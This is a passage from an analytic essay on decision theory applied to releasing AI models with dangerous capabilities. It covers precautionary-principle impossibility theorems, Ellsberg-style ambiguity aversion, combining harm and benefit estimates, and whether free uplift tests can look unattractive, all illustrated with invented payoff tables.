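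*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) shows that the precaution condition conflicts with transitivity even if its defenders allow benefits to make up for increases in risk of less than one point. Going from limited to wider release adds only 0.6 points of risk, and so does going from wider to public release, so the developer may judge each step at least as good as staying put. By transitivity, public release is then at least as good as limited release. But the two steps together add 1.2 points, so the precaution condition still requires the developer to prefer limited release. The proof doesn't need dominance, and the benefits only have to make up for the added risk, not match it exactly.

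A developer that compares each new model with the last one may find every increase in danger small and worth accepting. After several releases, it may be offering a model that it would have refused to release in a single step.

### Boyer-Kassem's objections

Boyer-Kassem accepts Peterson's logic, as Peterson (2017) notes in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, but disputes the premises. His objection about scope is that the theorem assumes people can list the possible outcomes. It may therefore not apply when they can't, which is when many writers think precaution matters most. For example, before scientists discovered that the chemicals in refrigerators were destroying the ozone layer, no list of outcomes would have included that damage.

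This limits what Peterson proved, but it doesn't help developers much. Stewart doubts that the principle has any interesting use unless people can specify the outcomes at least provisionally, and the theorem allows the list of outcomes to be vague or temporary. Stefánsson adds that nobody has yet formulated a plausible and precise decision rule, cautious or not, for cases where people know their list is incomplete. Developers also have a list of the dangers they worry about most, such as pandemics and attacks on hospitals.

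Boyer-Kassem also rejects the trade-off condition. He argues that catastrophes get separate treatment because ordinary benefits cannot make up for them, so anyone who accepts the principle already denies the condition, and the contradiction is unsurprising. Steel objected more narrowly that people who can rank harms only as "poor" or "catastrophic", and evidence only as "some" or "strong", cannot say what would exactly offset an increase.

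Steel's complaint fails against Stefánsson's proof because the proof doesn't require exact offsetting. Boyer-Kassem's objection is more serious, but accepting it means refusing every such trade-off. Stefánsson finds that view too implausible to discuss at length and points out that most defenders of the principle also reject it. One of his examples is AI research, which most people support despite warnings of catastrophe because they expect benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and more accurate diagnoses.

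Boyer-Kassem's last objection is that Peterson's precaution condition takes into account only the most likely catastrophe for each option. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant with two possible repair plans. To put figures on his example, suppose the first plan would kill the repair team in one scenario, which has a 10 per cent chance. The second would kill them in five scenarios with a 4 per cent chance each, or 20 per cent altogether. Peterson's condition compares 10 per cent with 4 per cent and so favours the second plan, even though it is twice as likely to kill the team.

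Stefánsson answers that scenarios with the same outcomes should be merged into one, which gives the right result here. He concedes that several different catastrophes could still cause problems. But any general principle of precaution should also work in the simple case where each option can lead to only one catastrophe, and the contradiction arises there too.

### Stewart's more general theorems

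Peterson assumes in the ordering condition that people can rank any two options. Boyer-Kassem doubted that anyone could extend the theorem to options that people cannot compare, such as one that saves lives and another that preserves a species. Stewart extends the theorem to such options by asking only which options are acceptable in a given choice. Two options may both be acceptable because they are equally good, or because nobody can say which is better. Stewart also allows for likelihoods that cannot be compared.

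His version of the main theorem does not assume ordering or dominance. It shows that the precaution condition cannot hold if there is even one pair of options in which the option sufficiently more likely to cause a catastrophe is still acceptable. If a developer would accept public release over limited release in the table, that pair is enough to rule the condition out.

The theorem is so general that it nearly restates the disagreement. The precaution condition always rules out a certain kind of option, which the other condition sometimes allows. Stewart admits that his condition barely resembles Peterson's original trade-off condition. Still, the result is useful because it shows that defenders of the precautionary principle cannot avoid the conflict merely by saying that lives and money are hard to compare. They have to reject every option of that kind or weaken the precaution condition.

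Stewart also extends Peterson's simpler theorem, which concerns a rule that treats two options as equally good if they are equally likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose two options each have a 3 per cent chance of causing a pandemic, but the first is more likely to cause one that kills ten million people and the second is more likely to cause one that kills a million. The rule treats them as equally good, although the second is plainly better. This result is less damaging because a defender of the rule can drop the clause about equal likelihood and keep the rest.

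### Which versions escape

These theorems apply only to rules for choosing between actions when people can compare at least some likelihoods. They don't apply to the weak principle if it only rules out lack of proof as an excuse for delay, or to versions about what to believe, how to set up a decision or which decision rule to adopt. Stefánsson also exempts complete ignorance, where nobody can say that one outcome is more likely than another, but this rarely describes AI releases because test results usually support some comparisons.

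Lexical models rank options consistently but reject the trade-off condition, so their defenders have to accept that a tiny difference in the risk of catastrophe can outweigh any ordinary benefit.

A version of the principle with a fixed limit avoids the contradiction with transitivity but has another problem. Suppose a regulator approves any model whose chance of causing a catastrophe is below 1 per cent. Twenty developers each submit a model with a 0.1 per cent chance, and the risks are independent. The regulator approves all twenty, although together they have about a 2 per cent chance of causing at least one catastrophe. It would have refused the same models if a single developer had submitted them together. Stefánsson shows that this can happen even when the risks don't interact. To avoid it, the regulator would have to consider in advance every model that anyone might submit. The strong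 principle has this problem whenever it requires each developer to prove that a risk is below a fixed figure.

A regulator could instead cap the total risk and divide the allowance among developers, as some governments do with pollution permits. Whether one model was acceptable would then depend on how much of the allowance other developers had already used. That seems reasonable for a shared danger, but the regulator would need risk estimates precise enough to add together.

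Stewart proposes using both trade-offs and precaution, one after the other. A person first discards any option that does not have the highest expected value under at least one probability the evidence allows. From the remaining options, they choose the one whose lowest expected value is highest. In the original release example, withholding never has the highest expected value, so the developer discards it. Public release and staged release each have the highest expected value for part of the probability range. Staged release has the higher lowest expected value (5 against −2), so the developer chooses it.

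The order of the two steps can change the decision. If state A included a catastrophe that only withholding could prevent, a developer who considered catastrophe first would withhold the model. Under Stewart's rule, the developer would stage the release, provided the payoffs in the table already reflected how bad the catastrophe was.

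## Ambiguity aversion and how it weighs a range of estimates

The second step of Stewart's rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. This is a form of ambiguity aversion, a preference for options with known probabilities over options with unknown ones. People show this preference in simple gambles, and economists have built several exact rules to describe it. The rules differ in how much extra weight they put on the unfavourable end of a range of estimates. A developer using any of them must also decide whether to be pessimistic about harm and benefit separately or about the two together.

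### Ellsberg's urn

The standard example comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, which describes an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A person can choose between bets on the colour of one ball drawn at random.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
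| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Most people prefer I to II and IV to III, choosing the known chance each time. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the probabilities of red, black and yellow. Someone who maximises expected value and prefers I to II must think r > b. If they also prefer IV to III, they must think b + y > r + y, which means b > r. No probabilities satisfy both conditions. This is true whatever the size of the prize or the person's attitude to money, because every bet has the same two outcomes.

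The usual choices violate the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which Savage derived the expected utility rule. Under this principle, a change that affects both options equally should not affect the choice between them. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and Bets III and IV are the same two bets with $100 added on yellow. Ellsberg put the problem to people who knew the axioms well, and several of them, including Savage, kept to their choices after thinking it over. His evidence was informal, but *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) reports that later experiments confirmed the pattern.

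Someone using maximin would be indifferent between all four bets, since each has a worst outcome of $0. People who make the usual choices are therefore using what they know about the probabilities. They will also accept slightly worse odds to avoid ambiguity, but not much worse odds. Ellsberg describes a second problem with two urns, one holding red and black balls in unknown proportions and the other holding equal numbers of each. Many people still prefer to bet on red from the urn with the known mix when its share of red falls to 49 per cent, but they switch to the other urn if that share falls far enough.

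### The lowest expected value

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a set of axioms that lead to maxmin expected utility. Let C be the set of probability assignments that the evidence leaves open, and let EU_π(x) be the expected utility of option *x* under the assignment π. The rule selects the option that achieves

max over x in X of [ min over π in C of EU_π(x) ].

Suppose winning is worth 1 and the urn could contain anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls. Bets I to IV then score 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, which matches the usual choices. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that a much narrower range also matches those choices, as long as it includes numbers both below and above 30. With the widest range, bet III oddly scores no more than bet I, although it wins on yellow as well as red. Bet III scores higher than bet I if we know that the urn contains at least one yellow ball.

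In the release example, C contains every value of *p*, the probability of state A, from 0.05 to 0.30. Both kinds of release do worst at 0.30, where the expected values are 5 for staged release, 0 for withholding and −2 for public release, so the developer stages the release. Each percentage point added to *p* lowers the expected value of public release by 1.4 and of staged release by only 0.5, so staged release loses less if *p* is near the top of the range.

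Only the high end of the range affects the decision here, so whoever sets it has a lot of influence. The developer would release the model publicly if the high end were below 2/9 and withhold it if the high end were above 0.4. If nine advisers put *p* at 0.10 and a tenth says it could be 0.45, a developer who extends the range to include the tenth opinion will withhold the model, because staged release would then score −2.5. Maximin has the same problem in a more extreme form. It coincides with maxmin expected utility if *p* could be anything from 0 to 1. If the range shrinks to a single figure, maxmin expected utility becomes ordinary expected value.

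### Mixing the worst case with something better

Ellsberg himself thought that people who looked only at the lowest expected value would ignore evidence they actually have. He proposed giving each option the score

ρ × (expected value on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected value),

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the best estimate. If the best estimate of *p* is 0.175, public release scores 17.5ρ − 2 and staged release scores 6.25ρ + 5. Public release is ahead once ρ exceeds about 0.62. A developer with ρ at one quarter would stage the release, and one with ρ at three quarters would make it public.

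This rule is attractive for developers because its results move gradually towards those of expected value as new tests make them more confident in an estimate, even if the tests don't change the estimate or the range. Ellsberg also thought that confidence depends on more than the amount of evidence. Someone with plenty of data can still be unsure if the data are unreliable or the experts disagree, as is the case with much of the evidence on uplift.

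A better-known version replaces the best estimate with the highest expected value. If *a* is the weight on the worst case, an option's score is

a × (lowest expected value) + (1 − a) × (highest expected value).

At p = 0.05, public release is worth 33 and staged release 17.5. The scores are therefore:

- public release: −2a + 33(1 − a) = 33 − 35a
- staged release: 5a + 17.5(1 − a) = 17.5 − 12.5a

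Public release scores best only when *a* is below 15.5/22.5, or about 0.69. At *a* = 0.5, the scores equal those at the midpoint of the range, 15.5 and 11.25. A developer can therefore be fairly pessimistic, with *a* at 0.65, and still release the model to everyone.

Machina and Siniscalchi warn against treating *a* as a measure of how much somebody dislikes ambiguity. In the urn example, a person who thinks there could be 0 to 60 black balls and puts a weight of two thirds on the worst case makes the same choices as a completely pessimistic person who thinks there are between 20 and 40. Likewise, a developer with *a* at 0.8 and a range of 0.05 to 0.30 ranks the options the same way as a completely pessimistic developer with a range of 0.05 to 0.25. Outsiders who see only the decision can't tell whether the developer had a wide range of estimates or a strong dislike of ambiguity. The developer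 would have to publish both the range and the weight for others to be able to criticize its reasoning.

### The smooth model

The weighted version ignores everything between the two ends of the range. In 2005 Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed the smooth model, which can use every value in the range. The developer gives each possible value of *p* a weight, m(p), and works out the option's expected value for each one, EV_p(x). The developer then applies a function φ to those expected values before averaging them:

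V(x) = Σ m(p) · φ(EV_p(x)).

If φ is a straight line, the result is the same as expected value at the average *p*. If φ flattens as expected values rise, a low expected value reduces the score more than an equally distant high one increases it, so the developer is ambiguity averse. A common choice is φ(z) = −e^(−kz), where a larger *k* means more aversion.

Suppose the developer gives p = 0.05 and p = 0.30 equal weight. The easiest way to read the scores is to convert each one back into the certain payoff that would be just as good:

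−(1/k) × ln[ ½e^(−k × EV at 0.05) + ½e^(−k × EV at 0.30) ].

For public release at k = 0.02, the expected values of 33 and −2 become 0.517 and 1.041 inside the brackets. Their average is 0.779, which converts to a certain payoff of 12.5. The other results are:

| Aversion, *k* | Public release | Staged release |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 15.5 | 11.25 |
| 0.02 | 12.5 | 10.9 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 9.4 |
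| Extremely large | −2 | 5 |

The developer switches from public to staged release when *k* reaches about 0.034. As *k* rises further, the results approach those of maxmin expected utility.

The smooth model is less sensitive to one extreme opinion than maxmin expected utility is. Suppose the developer gives a 2 per cent weight to the adviser whose estimate is 0.45 and splits the rest equally between 0.05 and 0.30. At k = 0.1, the value of staged release falls only from 9.4 to 9.0, and staged release still ranks first. Under maxmin expected utility, the same adviser could cause the developer to withhold the model.

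The size of the stakes also matters in the exponential version, because doubling every payoff affects the ranking in the same way as doubling *k*. A developer with *k* at 0.02 would release the original model publicly but would stage the release of a model with twice the gains and losses. Ellsberg imagines a person like this, who trusts a best guess when betting pennies but looks at the worst case when the stakes are important. The weighted rule ranks the options the same way at any scale.

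However, the smooth model requires weights for the different values of *p*, and a developer who used a range to avoid choosing a single figure may have no basis for setting them. Equal weights on 0.05 and 0.30 are as arbitrary as the midpoint. Machina and Siniscalchi add that in general we can't use someone's choices to tell the weights apart from φ, so outsiders would have the same trouble interpreting a decision as they do under the weighted rule.

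### Unknown probabilities and bad outcomes

In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak distinguishes ambiguity aversion from risk avoidance, which is easily confused with it. An ambiguity-averse person cannot settle on exact probabilities and decides as if the unfavourable ones were true, whereas a risk-avoidant person gives worse outcomes more weight even when the probabilities are exact.

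If further testing established that *p* was exactly 0.175, no ambiguity would remain, so an ambiguity-averse developer with no other reason for caution would release the model publicly. The risk-avoidant developer from the earlier example, who squares the chance of the better state, would still stage the release.

A developer can also have both attitudes. At p = 0.30 the chance of the better state is 0.7, and its square is 0.49. The scores are then:

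- public release: −100 + 0.49 × 140 = −31.4
- staged release: −30 + 0.49 × 50 = −5.5
- withholding: 0

This developer withholds the model, although either attitude alone would lead to staged release. A company that takes the high end of a range and then adds a margin for bad outcomes may therefore be more cautious than it intended.

Repetition affects the two attitudes differently. Buchak compares a coin flip that pays ten dollars or nothing with a certain four dollars. People can reasonably disagree about a single flip, but almost everyone should take the flips over a long series, because they will average close to five dollars. Similarly, if *p* were known to be 0.175 for each of 100 independent public releases, the expected total would be 1,550 and the chance of an overall loss would be less than 1 per cent. But if *p* is a single unknown figure that applies to every release, the expected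 total could be anything from −200 to 3,300. More releases do not narrow that range unless the developer learns from the earlier ones.

Buchak argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle, because it identifies the ethical facts that ought to matter to people who hold the principle. The release example gives this some support. When testing shows that *p* is 0.175, the ambiguity-averse developer widens access, although the hospitals that could be attacked are in no less danger than the developer's earlier best estimate implied. But risk-avoidance does not help a developer who doubts the estimate, and most developers are in that position. They may have good reasons to be both risk-avoidant and ambiguity-averse, provided they don't count the same worry twice.

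### States nobody has listed

So far the developer has had a complete list of states and been unsure only of their probabilities. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, propose a way to act when the list may be incomplete. They give each state a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs on the list, and they add a residual state for "none of the above". Unlike probabilities, the degrees need not add up to 1, so a developer can take an outlandish scenario more seriously without taking the others less seriously.

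Nobody knows the payoffs in the residual state, but the developer may be able to bound how much better one option would be than another. Suppose states A and B have weights of 0.175 and 0.825, so that public release is ahead of staged release by 4.25, and the residual state has a weight of 0.1. If staging would be better by at least 50 in any unlisted state, that adds at least 5 in its favour, so the developer should stage the release. If staging could be better by anywhere from 20 to 500, neither option is definitely better overall.

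Dominitz and Manski find that this weighting doesn't work well with maximin. If every payoff is positive, a state considered impossible gets a weight of zero, so its score is zero under every option. Zero is then the worst score for every option, and all the options tie. Dominitz and Manski therefore apply the weights to expected value and minimax regret instead.

The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin argue that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks alone will underestimate the harm from an unfamiliar option. This is a reason for caution about release, but it depends on the factual claim that most surprises are unpleasant. A developer who believes that claim can include it when setting the bounds of the range of estimates, where others can dispute it.

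### Netting harm against benefit

Each payoff in the release table is the harm that defenders prevent minus the harm that attackers do. In practice a developer starts with a separate estimate of each, and how it combines them can matter more than which rule it then applies.

Suppose a release would add between 20 and 100 units of harm through attackers and prevent between 10 and 80 through defenders. These figures are invented too. If the developer takes the worst of each, the net result is 10 − 100 = −90. For this to happen, the model would have to be extremely useful to attackers and barely useful to defenders. But both estimates depend partly on how capable the model is. Let *c* run from 0 for the least capable model that the evidence allows to 1 for the most capable, and suppose that it determines both quantities:

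- harm added: 20 + 80c
- harm prevented: 10 + 70c
- net result: −10 − 10c

The worst net result is now −20, when c = 1. A developer who combines the worst case from each of the same two ranges gets −90.

The urn shows why we should use the combined figure when we know how the two quantities are related. Bet IV, on both black and yellow, wins two thirds of the time, because an urn with fewer black balls has more yellow ones. Adding the worst cases for the two colours would make the bet seem worthless, since a bet on either colour alone could have no chance of winning. Under maxmin expected utility, a person evaluates the whole bet for one possible urn at a time. A developer should likewise evaluate harm and benefit together for each possible state of the world, and only then look for the worst case.

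With these figures, release does net harm at every level of capability, so the developer withholds the model whichever way it combines the estimates. The method changes the decision if the model also brings a guaranteed benefit of 30, perhaps from ordinary programming work. The joint result is then between +10 and +20, so release is better than withholding at every level of capability. The separate worst cases give −60, so a developer using them would still withhold the model.

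Whether harm and benefit rise together depends on what the developer is unsure about. Higher model capability increases both, but slower patching increases harm and reduces benefit, because attackers have more time and defenders are protected later. If patching speed were the main unknown, −90 might be a realistic worst case after all. The slow repair of the flaws found during Project Glasswing suggests that patching speed matters a great deal for open-source software.

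The developer could allow for both kinds of uncertainty. If the harm prevented might be up to 20 units less than capability alone would suggest, the worst net result is 60 − 100 = −40. Adding the certain benefit of 30 brings this to −10, so a developer using maxmin expected utility would still withhold the model, but by a much smaller margin than it would using separate worst cases. In biology, harm and benefit are probably less closely connected, because a model could help novices much more than trained scientists, or the reverse. Separate worst cases are therefore easier to defend for biology than for a model that finds software flaws.

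Netting also raises the question of whether to count harm that will happen anyway. Return to the version of the release table in which attackers who already have other tools do damage of 150 in state B if defenders lack the model. All three options now do worst when *p* is 0.05, because state B has become the more dangerous state. Their lowest expected values are:

- public release: −109.5
- staged release: −125
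- withholding: −142.5

Subtracting 150 from every option in state B makes an ambiguity-averse developer switch to public release, just as adding $100 on yellow reverses the usual choice in Ellsberg's urn. Developers must therefore decide whether to be pessimistic about the total damage or only about the difference their own release makes. The total seems more relevant for someone responsible for protecting hospitals.

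### Pessimism about offence alone

A developer might use the worst-case estimate of the harm from attackers but the midpoint estimate of the benefit to defenders. With the figures above, that gives 45 − 100 = −55. *Asymmetry by Design* criticises a similar practice, judging a capability mainly by its harmful uses.

Ambiguity aversion doesn't justify the figure of −55. Harm of 100 comes with a benefit of 80 if harm and benefit rise together, and could come with a benefit of 10 if they are independent. The worst case would be −55 only if there were evidence that the benefit is never below 45 when the harm is 100. Without that evidence, the developer is applying maxmin expected utility to the harm and ordinary expected value to the benefit, although both are uncertain. It is therefore making a further value judgement that harm done with its model counts for more than harm its model could have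 prevented.

The judgement may still be right, and people who defend it usually appeal to responsibility. If a company releases a model and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital, the company has contributed to the attack. If it withholds the model and another criminal exploits an unpatched flaw, it has only failed to help. Many people think the duty not to contribute to harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it. This reason applies most clearly to a private company with no special duty to protect anyone. It is weaker for a government deciding whether to forbid a release, because protecting the public is part of a government's job and the ban would keep defenders from getting the model.

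Another reason is that the people exposed to attacks never agreed to the danger. But neither did patients whose hospital remains vulnerable because the model was withheld. Buchak argues for caution on behalf of people whose attitude to risk is unknown, and her argument supports giving extra weight to the worst outcomes for everybody affected, whether those outcomes result from release or from withholding.

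Irreversibility is a better reason for caution when the developer might publish a model's weights, though not when it can end access at any time. But the harm to anyone attacked during a delay is also irreversible.

Grant and Quiggin's point about unpleasant surprises could also support pessimism about offence. Attackers look for uses that nobody has defended against, so the surprises they cause will be harmful. Defenders can cause pleasant surprises, for example by finding a way to remove a whole class of flaws at once, but those may take longer to take effect. This would justify a higher estimate of the harm, with the evidence for it stated, but not ignoring the uncertainty about the benefit.

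The main objection is that one-sided pessimism, like the strong precautionary principle, can protect a dangerous status quo. Ellsberg noticed that his own rule tends to favour familiar activities because people feel they know the risks. He warned that this confidence may come from overlooking some "treacherous possibilities". Withholding a model may look safe for the same reason.

A developer who still thinks harm from attackers deserves more weight can state that weight as a number. Setting the harm at 100 instead of its midpoint of 60 has the same effect as using both midpoints and multiplying the harm by 1.67. If the developer published that multiplier, hospitals, software maintainers and regulators could argue about whether contributing to an attack is two thirds worse than failing to prevent one.

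## Objections to ambiguity aversion, and the replies

A developer who judges every option by the unfavourable end of a range may prefer not to test its model, even when the test is free. Critics take this as evidence that ambiguity aversion is irrational. Defenders can avoid the result or explain it, but each reply gives up something most people expect from a sensible rule.

### The sure-thing principle

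Savage introduced the sure-thing principle with a businessman who is considering buying a property and believes the next presidential election matters to the decision. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and he would buy if he knew the Republican would. So he should buy without knowing who will win.

The formal version concerns options that differ only if some event E happens. Write fEh for the option that pays what *f* pays if E happens and what *h* pays if it does not. For any *h* and *k*, the principle requires that

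fEh is at least as good as gEh exactly when fEk is at least as good as gEk.

Most people's choices in Ellsberg's urn problem break this rule. If E is the event that the ball is not yellow, whether people prefer to bet on red or black depends on what the bets pay if the ball is yellow.

The violation matters more when people learn something before they choose. Suppose someone plans to take Bet IV rather than Bet III and then hears that the ball is not yellow. They must now choose between $100 on red and $100 on black. If the urn could hold anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls, red has a chance of at least one third and black may have no chance at all. Under maxmin expected utility, they abandon their plan and switch to red. Siniscalchi explains in *Two out of three ain’t bad* that people who obey the sure-thing principle never have to do this, because their preferences before they learn something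 already settle what they should prefer afterwards.

### A coin bet that looks worse after any news

Somebody has tossed a fair coin and hidden the result. A bet on it wins 10 on heads and loses 6 on tails, so its expected value is +2. Let H be an unrelated claim whose probability, *h*, lies somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. Before deciding whether to bet, a person can find out for free which of these statements is true:

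- The coin landed heads if and only if H is true.
- The coin landed heads if and only if H is false.

The statement that heads goes with H is true if the coin landed heads and H is true, which has probability h/2, or if it landed tails and H is false, which has probability (1 − h)/2. These probabilities add up to 1/2, so the chance of heads given this statement is (h/2) ÷ (1/2) = h. Given the other statement, it is 1 − h. Either way, the chance of heads, which was exactly 0.5, could now be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Philosophers call this widening "dilation". The bet's lowest expected value falls to 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4, so a person using maxmin expected utility refuses it whichever statement they learn.

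If they think ahead, they can predict that they will refuse the bet if they find out and accept it if they don't. Refusing is worth 0 and accepting is worth 2, so they would pay any amount below 2 to avoid finding out.

Nobody with a single figure for *h* would do so. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone with exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) sets out his reasoning. Someone who has the evidence can choose the best option for each possible finding, while someone without it has to choose one option for all of them, so the expected value with the evidence is at least as high. If *h* is 0.9, for example, they accept the bet when heads goes with H, which is worth 8.4, and refuse it otherwise, so finding out is worth 4.2 on average. If *h* is 0.5, finding out is worth 2,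 the same as not finding out.

Bradley and Steele compare a range of probabilities to a committee whose members each have an exact probability. Each member would want to see the evidence before a bet if she alone decided whether to take it. But the committee decides, and under maxmin expected utility it refuses the bet whenever any member expects a loss. Because the members know this, they all prefer not to see the evidence.

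### Whether to run another uplift test

The coin example is artificial, because the news is evidence about heads only if one knows something about H. But an evaluator deciding whether to run another uplift test can face the same problem. Suppose the probability that a release would be safe is exactly 0.5, and release is worth 10 if it is safe and −6 if it is not. A good test always gives a clean result for a safe model and a worrying result for a dangerous one. A poor test is equally likely to give either result, whatever the model is like. The probability that the test is good, *h*, lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

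| Evidence | Chance that release is safe | Lowest expected value of release | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.5 | 2 | Release |
| Clean result | 0.55 to 0.95 | 2.8 | Release |
| Worrying result | 0.05 to 0.45 | −5.2 | Withhold |

The two results are equally likely, so a developer who runs the test releases the model half the time. The expected value of testing is 1 + 4*h*, which could be as low as 1.4. Releasing the model without the test is worth 2, so a developer using maxmin expected utility would give up as much as 0.6 to avoid a free test.

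The developer is afraid of overreacting to an unreliable test. A developer who knew that *h* was 0.1 would release the model despite a worrying result, because release would still be worth 1.2. A developer who knew only the range of *h* would withhold the model, since the test might be reliable. This fear disappears if the developer knows that *h* is at least 0.25, because testing is then worth at least 2. Evaluators could therefore make the test more attractive by first checking it on models whose dangers they already know.

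Outsiders would find it hard to tell this developer from one that avoids tests for commercial reasons, because both would release the model untested and say that a test result might mislead people.

### Choices that people would regret

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that if Ellsberg's choices are rational, so is behaviour that most economists would call absurd. In the working version, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), they count a choice as rational if the person does not regret it after somebody explains what it involves. They think aversion to information fails this test, since a statistician who chose not to look at some of the data ought to feel embarrassed.

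People who don't think ahead can do even worse. Suppose someone can have Bet III for free, or pay $1 for Bet IV with the right to switch from black to red if the ball turns out not to be yellow. They prefer Bet IV, so they pay. The ball isn't yellow, so they switch to red, which leaves them with Bet III and a dollar less.

Elga (2010) uses a pair of bets to argue in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities. Suppose a person can say only that the probability of a claim H is between 10 and 80 per cent. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, and Elga thinks nobody who knows both will be offered could rationally refuse both. But the lowest expected values of the bets are −$5 for A and −$7.50 for B, so a person who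 applied maxmin expected utility to each bet separately would refuse both.

A company could make this mistake by reviewing its products one at a time. Suppose it has a model that finds software flaws and a tool that shields unpatched software from attack. If maintainers patch slowly, the model does net harm of 10 and the tool has a net benefit of 15. If they patch quickly, the model has a net benefit of 15 and the tool, which slows computers down, does net harm of 10. Releasing both has a net benefit of 5 in either case, but a panel that judged each product by its worst case would reject both.

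However, Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that maxmin expected utility survives this argument if the person looks ahead. They can see that if they accept the bet against H, they will also accept the bet on H and gain $5 for certain, but if they refuse the first bet, they will refuse the second too. The remaining objection is that the rule can require people to pay to avoid information.

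Elga also criticises people who keep a range but act on its midpoint. If their range for H is 10 to 80 per cent, the midpoint is 45 per cent, so they would value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. If the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45 per cent, it seems too vague to support that price. The same criticism applies to the developer who used 0.175 because it was the midpoint of the range for *p*.

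Accepting Elga's conclusion would leave many disputes about releases unsettled. He allows that two rational people with the same evidence may have different exact probabilities. In the release example, one analyst could rationally put *p* at 0.175 and another at 0.25, and they would disagree about whether to make the model public.

### Caution when an opponent can change the odds

Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people make Ellsberg's choices out of a habit that usually serves them well. In ordinary life, somebody who offers a bet often knows more than the person taking it, or can change the odds. A buyer is right to be suspicious of a used car whose history only the seller knows. People then apply the same suspicion to an urn whose contents nobody can alter. On this account, ambiguity aversion is rational when an opponent can shift the probabilities, but a mistake otherwise.

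The distinction supports some of developers' caution. Attackers can look for targets that defenders have neglected, so the chance that an attack succeeds depends partly on an opponent's choices, whereas no opponent affects the chance that a novice's cell culture dies. A developer therefore has a better reason to assume the worst about which software attackers will choose than about how often novices fail in the laboratory.

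Al-Najjar and Weinstein prefer analysing the opponent's options with game theory to treating caution as a matter of taste. This is good advice when a developer knows roughly what attackers want and can do. Otherwise, the developer needs probabilities for the different types of attacker, and those may be as uncertain as *p*.

### Keeping to the plan

An agent can avoid paying not to learn the news by choosing a complete plan before learning anything and then sticking to it. In the coin example, the plan would be to accept the bet whatever the news is. The free news then does no harm, because the plan is worth exactly 2 for every value of *h*. If the bet is bad when heads goes with H, it is equally likely to be good when heads goes with the falsity of H.

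But keeping to the better plan may do no good either. In the test example, a plan to release the model only after a clean result could be worth as little as 1.4, while a plan to release it whatever the result is worth 2. A developer who kept to the better plan would therefore release the model even after a worrying result.

Following a plan can also make people's choices depend on money they have already spent. Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe a version of Ellsberg's urn with a prize of 10, in which a person can pay a fee in advance so that yellow wins as well. If the ball is not yellow, they then bet on red or black. With a fee of 3, paying and betting on black has a lowest expected value of 3.67, compared with 3.33 for not paying and betting on red. With a fee of 4, the lowest expected value of paying and betting on black falls to 2.67. Somebody who keeps to the best plan therefore bets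 on black if the fee was 3 and on red if it was 4, even though they have already paid or declined the fee when they choose a colour, and red and black offer the same prize in both cases.

The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff make such plans consistent by changing how people revise their estimates. With the fee of 3, for instance, a person would discard every estimate that puts fewer than 15 black balls in the urn. Red and black are then equally good, so the person can keep to the plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the person has no evidence against the discarded estimates and drops them only because they would upset the plan.

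This reply requires giving up the idea that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Elga raises the same objection using the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Whether she should bet on H cannot depend on whether somebody offered her another bet earlier, since her possible winnings are the same either way.

Unlike Sally, a company makes plans that other people rely on. If a developer has announced how it will respond to each test result, breaking that promise has consequences of its own. Elga accepts that somebody who finds it undesirable to break a plan has a reason to keep it. But the strength of that reason depends on how good the plan is, and a plan to release the model whatever the test finds is hard to defend.

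### Restricting the set of probabilities

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, prevent changes of mind by limiting which sets of probabilities a person may use. Suppose that a test will produce either finding F or finding G. If *m*, *p* and *q* are all in the set, the set must also include the combination

m(F) × p(given F) + m(G) × q(given G).

Epstein and Schneider call a set of estimates rectangular if the person may take the chance of each finding from one estimate and the consequences of each finding from others. A person who uses a rectangular set and updates every estimate in it by the usual rules of probability never wants to abandon a plan that was best under maxmin expected utility.

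The set in the coin example is not rectangular. The chance of heads could be 0.1 after either piece of news, so the enlarged set must include 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 as a possible chance of heads before the news. The bet's lowest expected value is then −4.4 from the start, so the person refuses it before learning anything and has no reason to pay to avoid the news.

The restriction works better for the uplift test. The chance that release is safe now runs from 0.30 to 0.70 before the test, so releasing the model untested could be worth as little as −1.2. Testing is still worth at least 1.4, so the developer runs the test.

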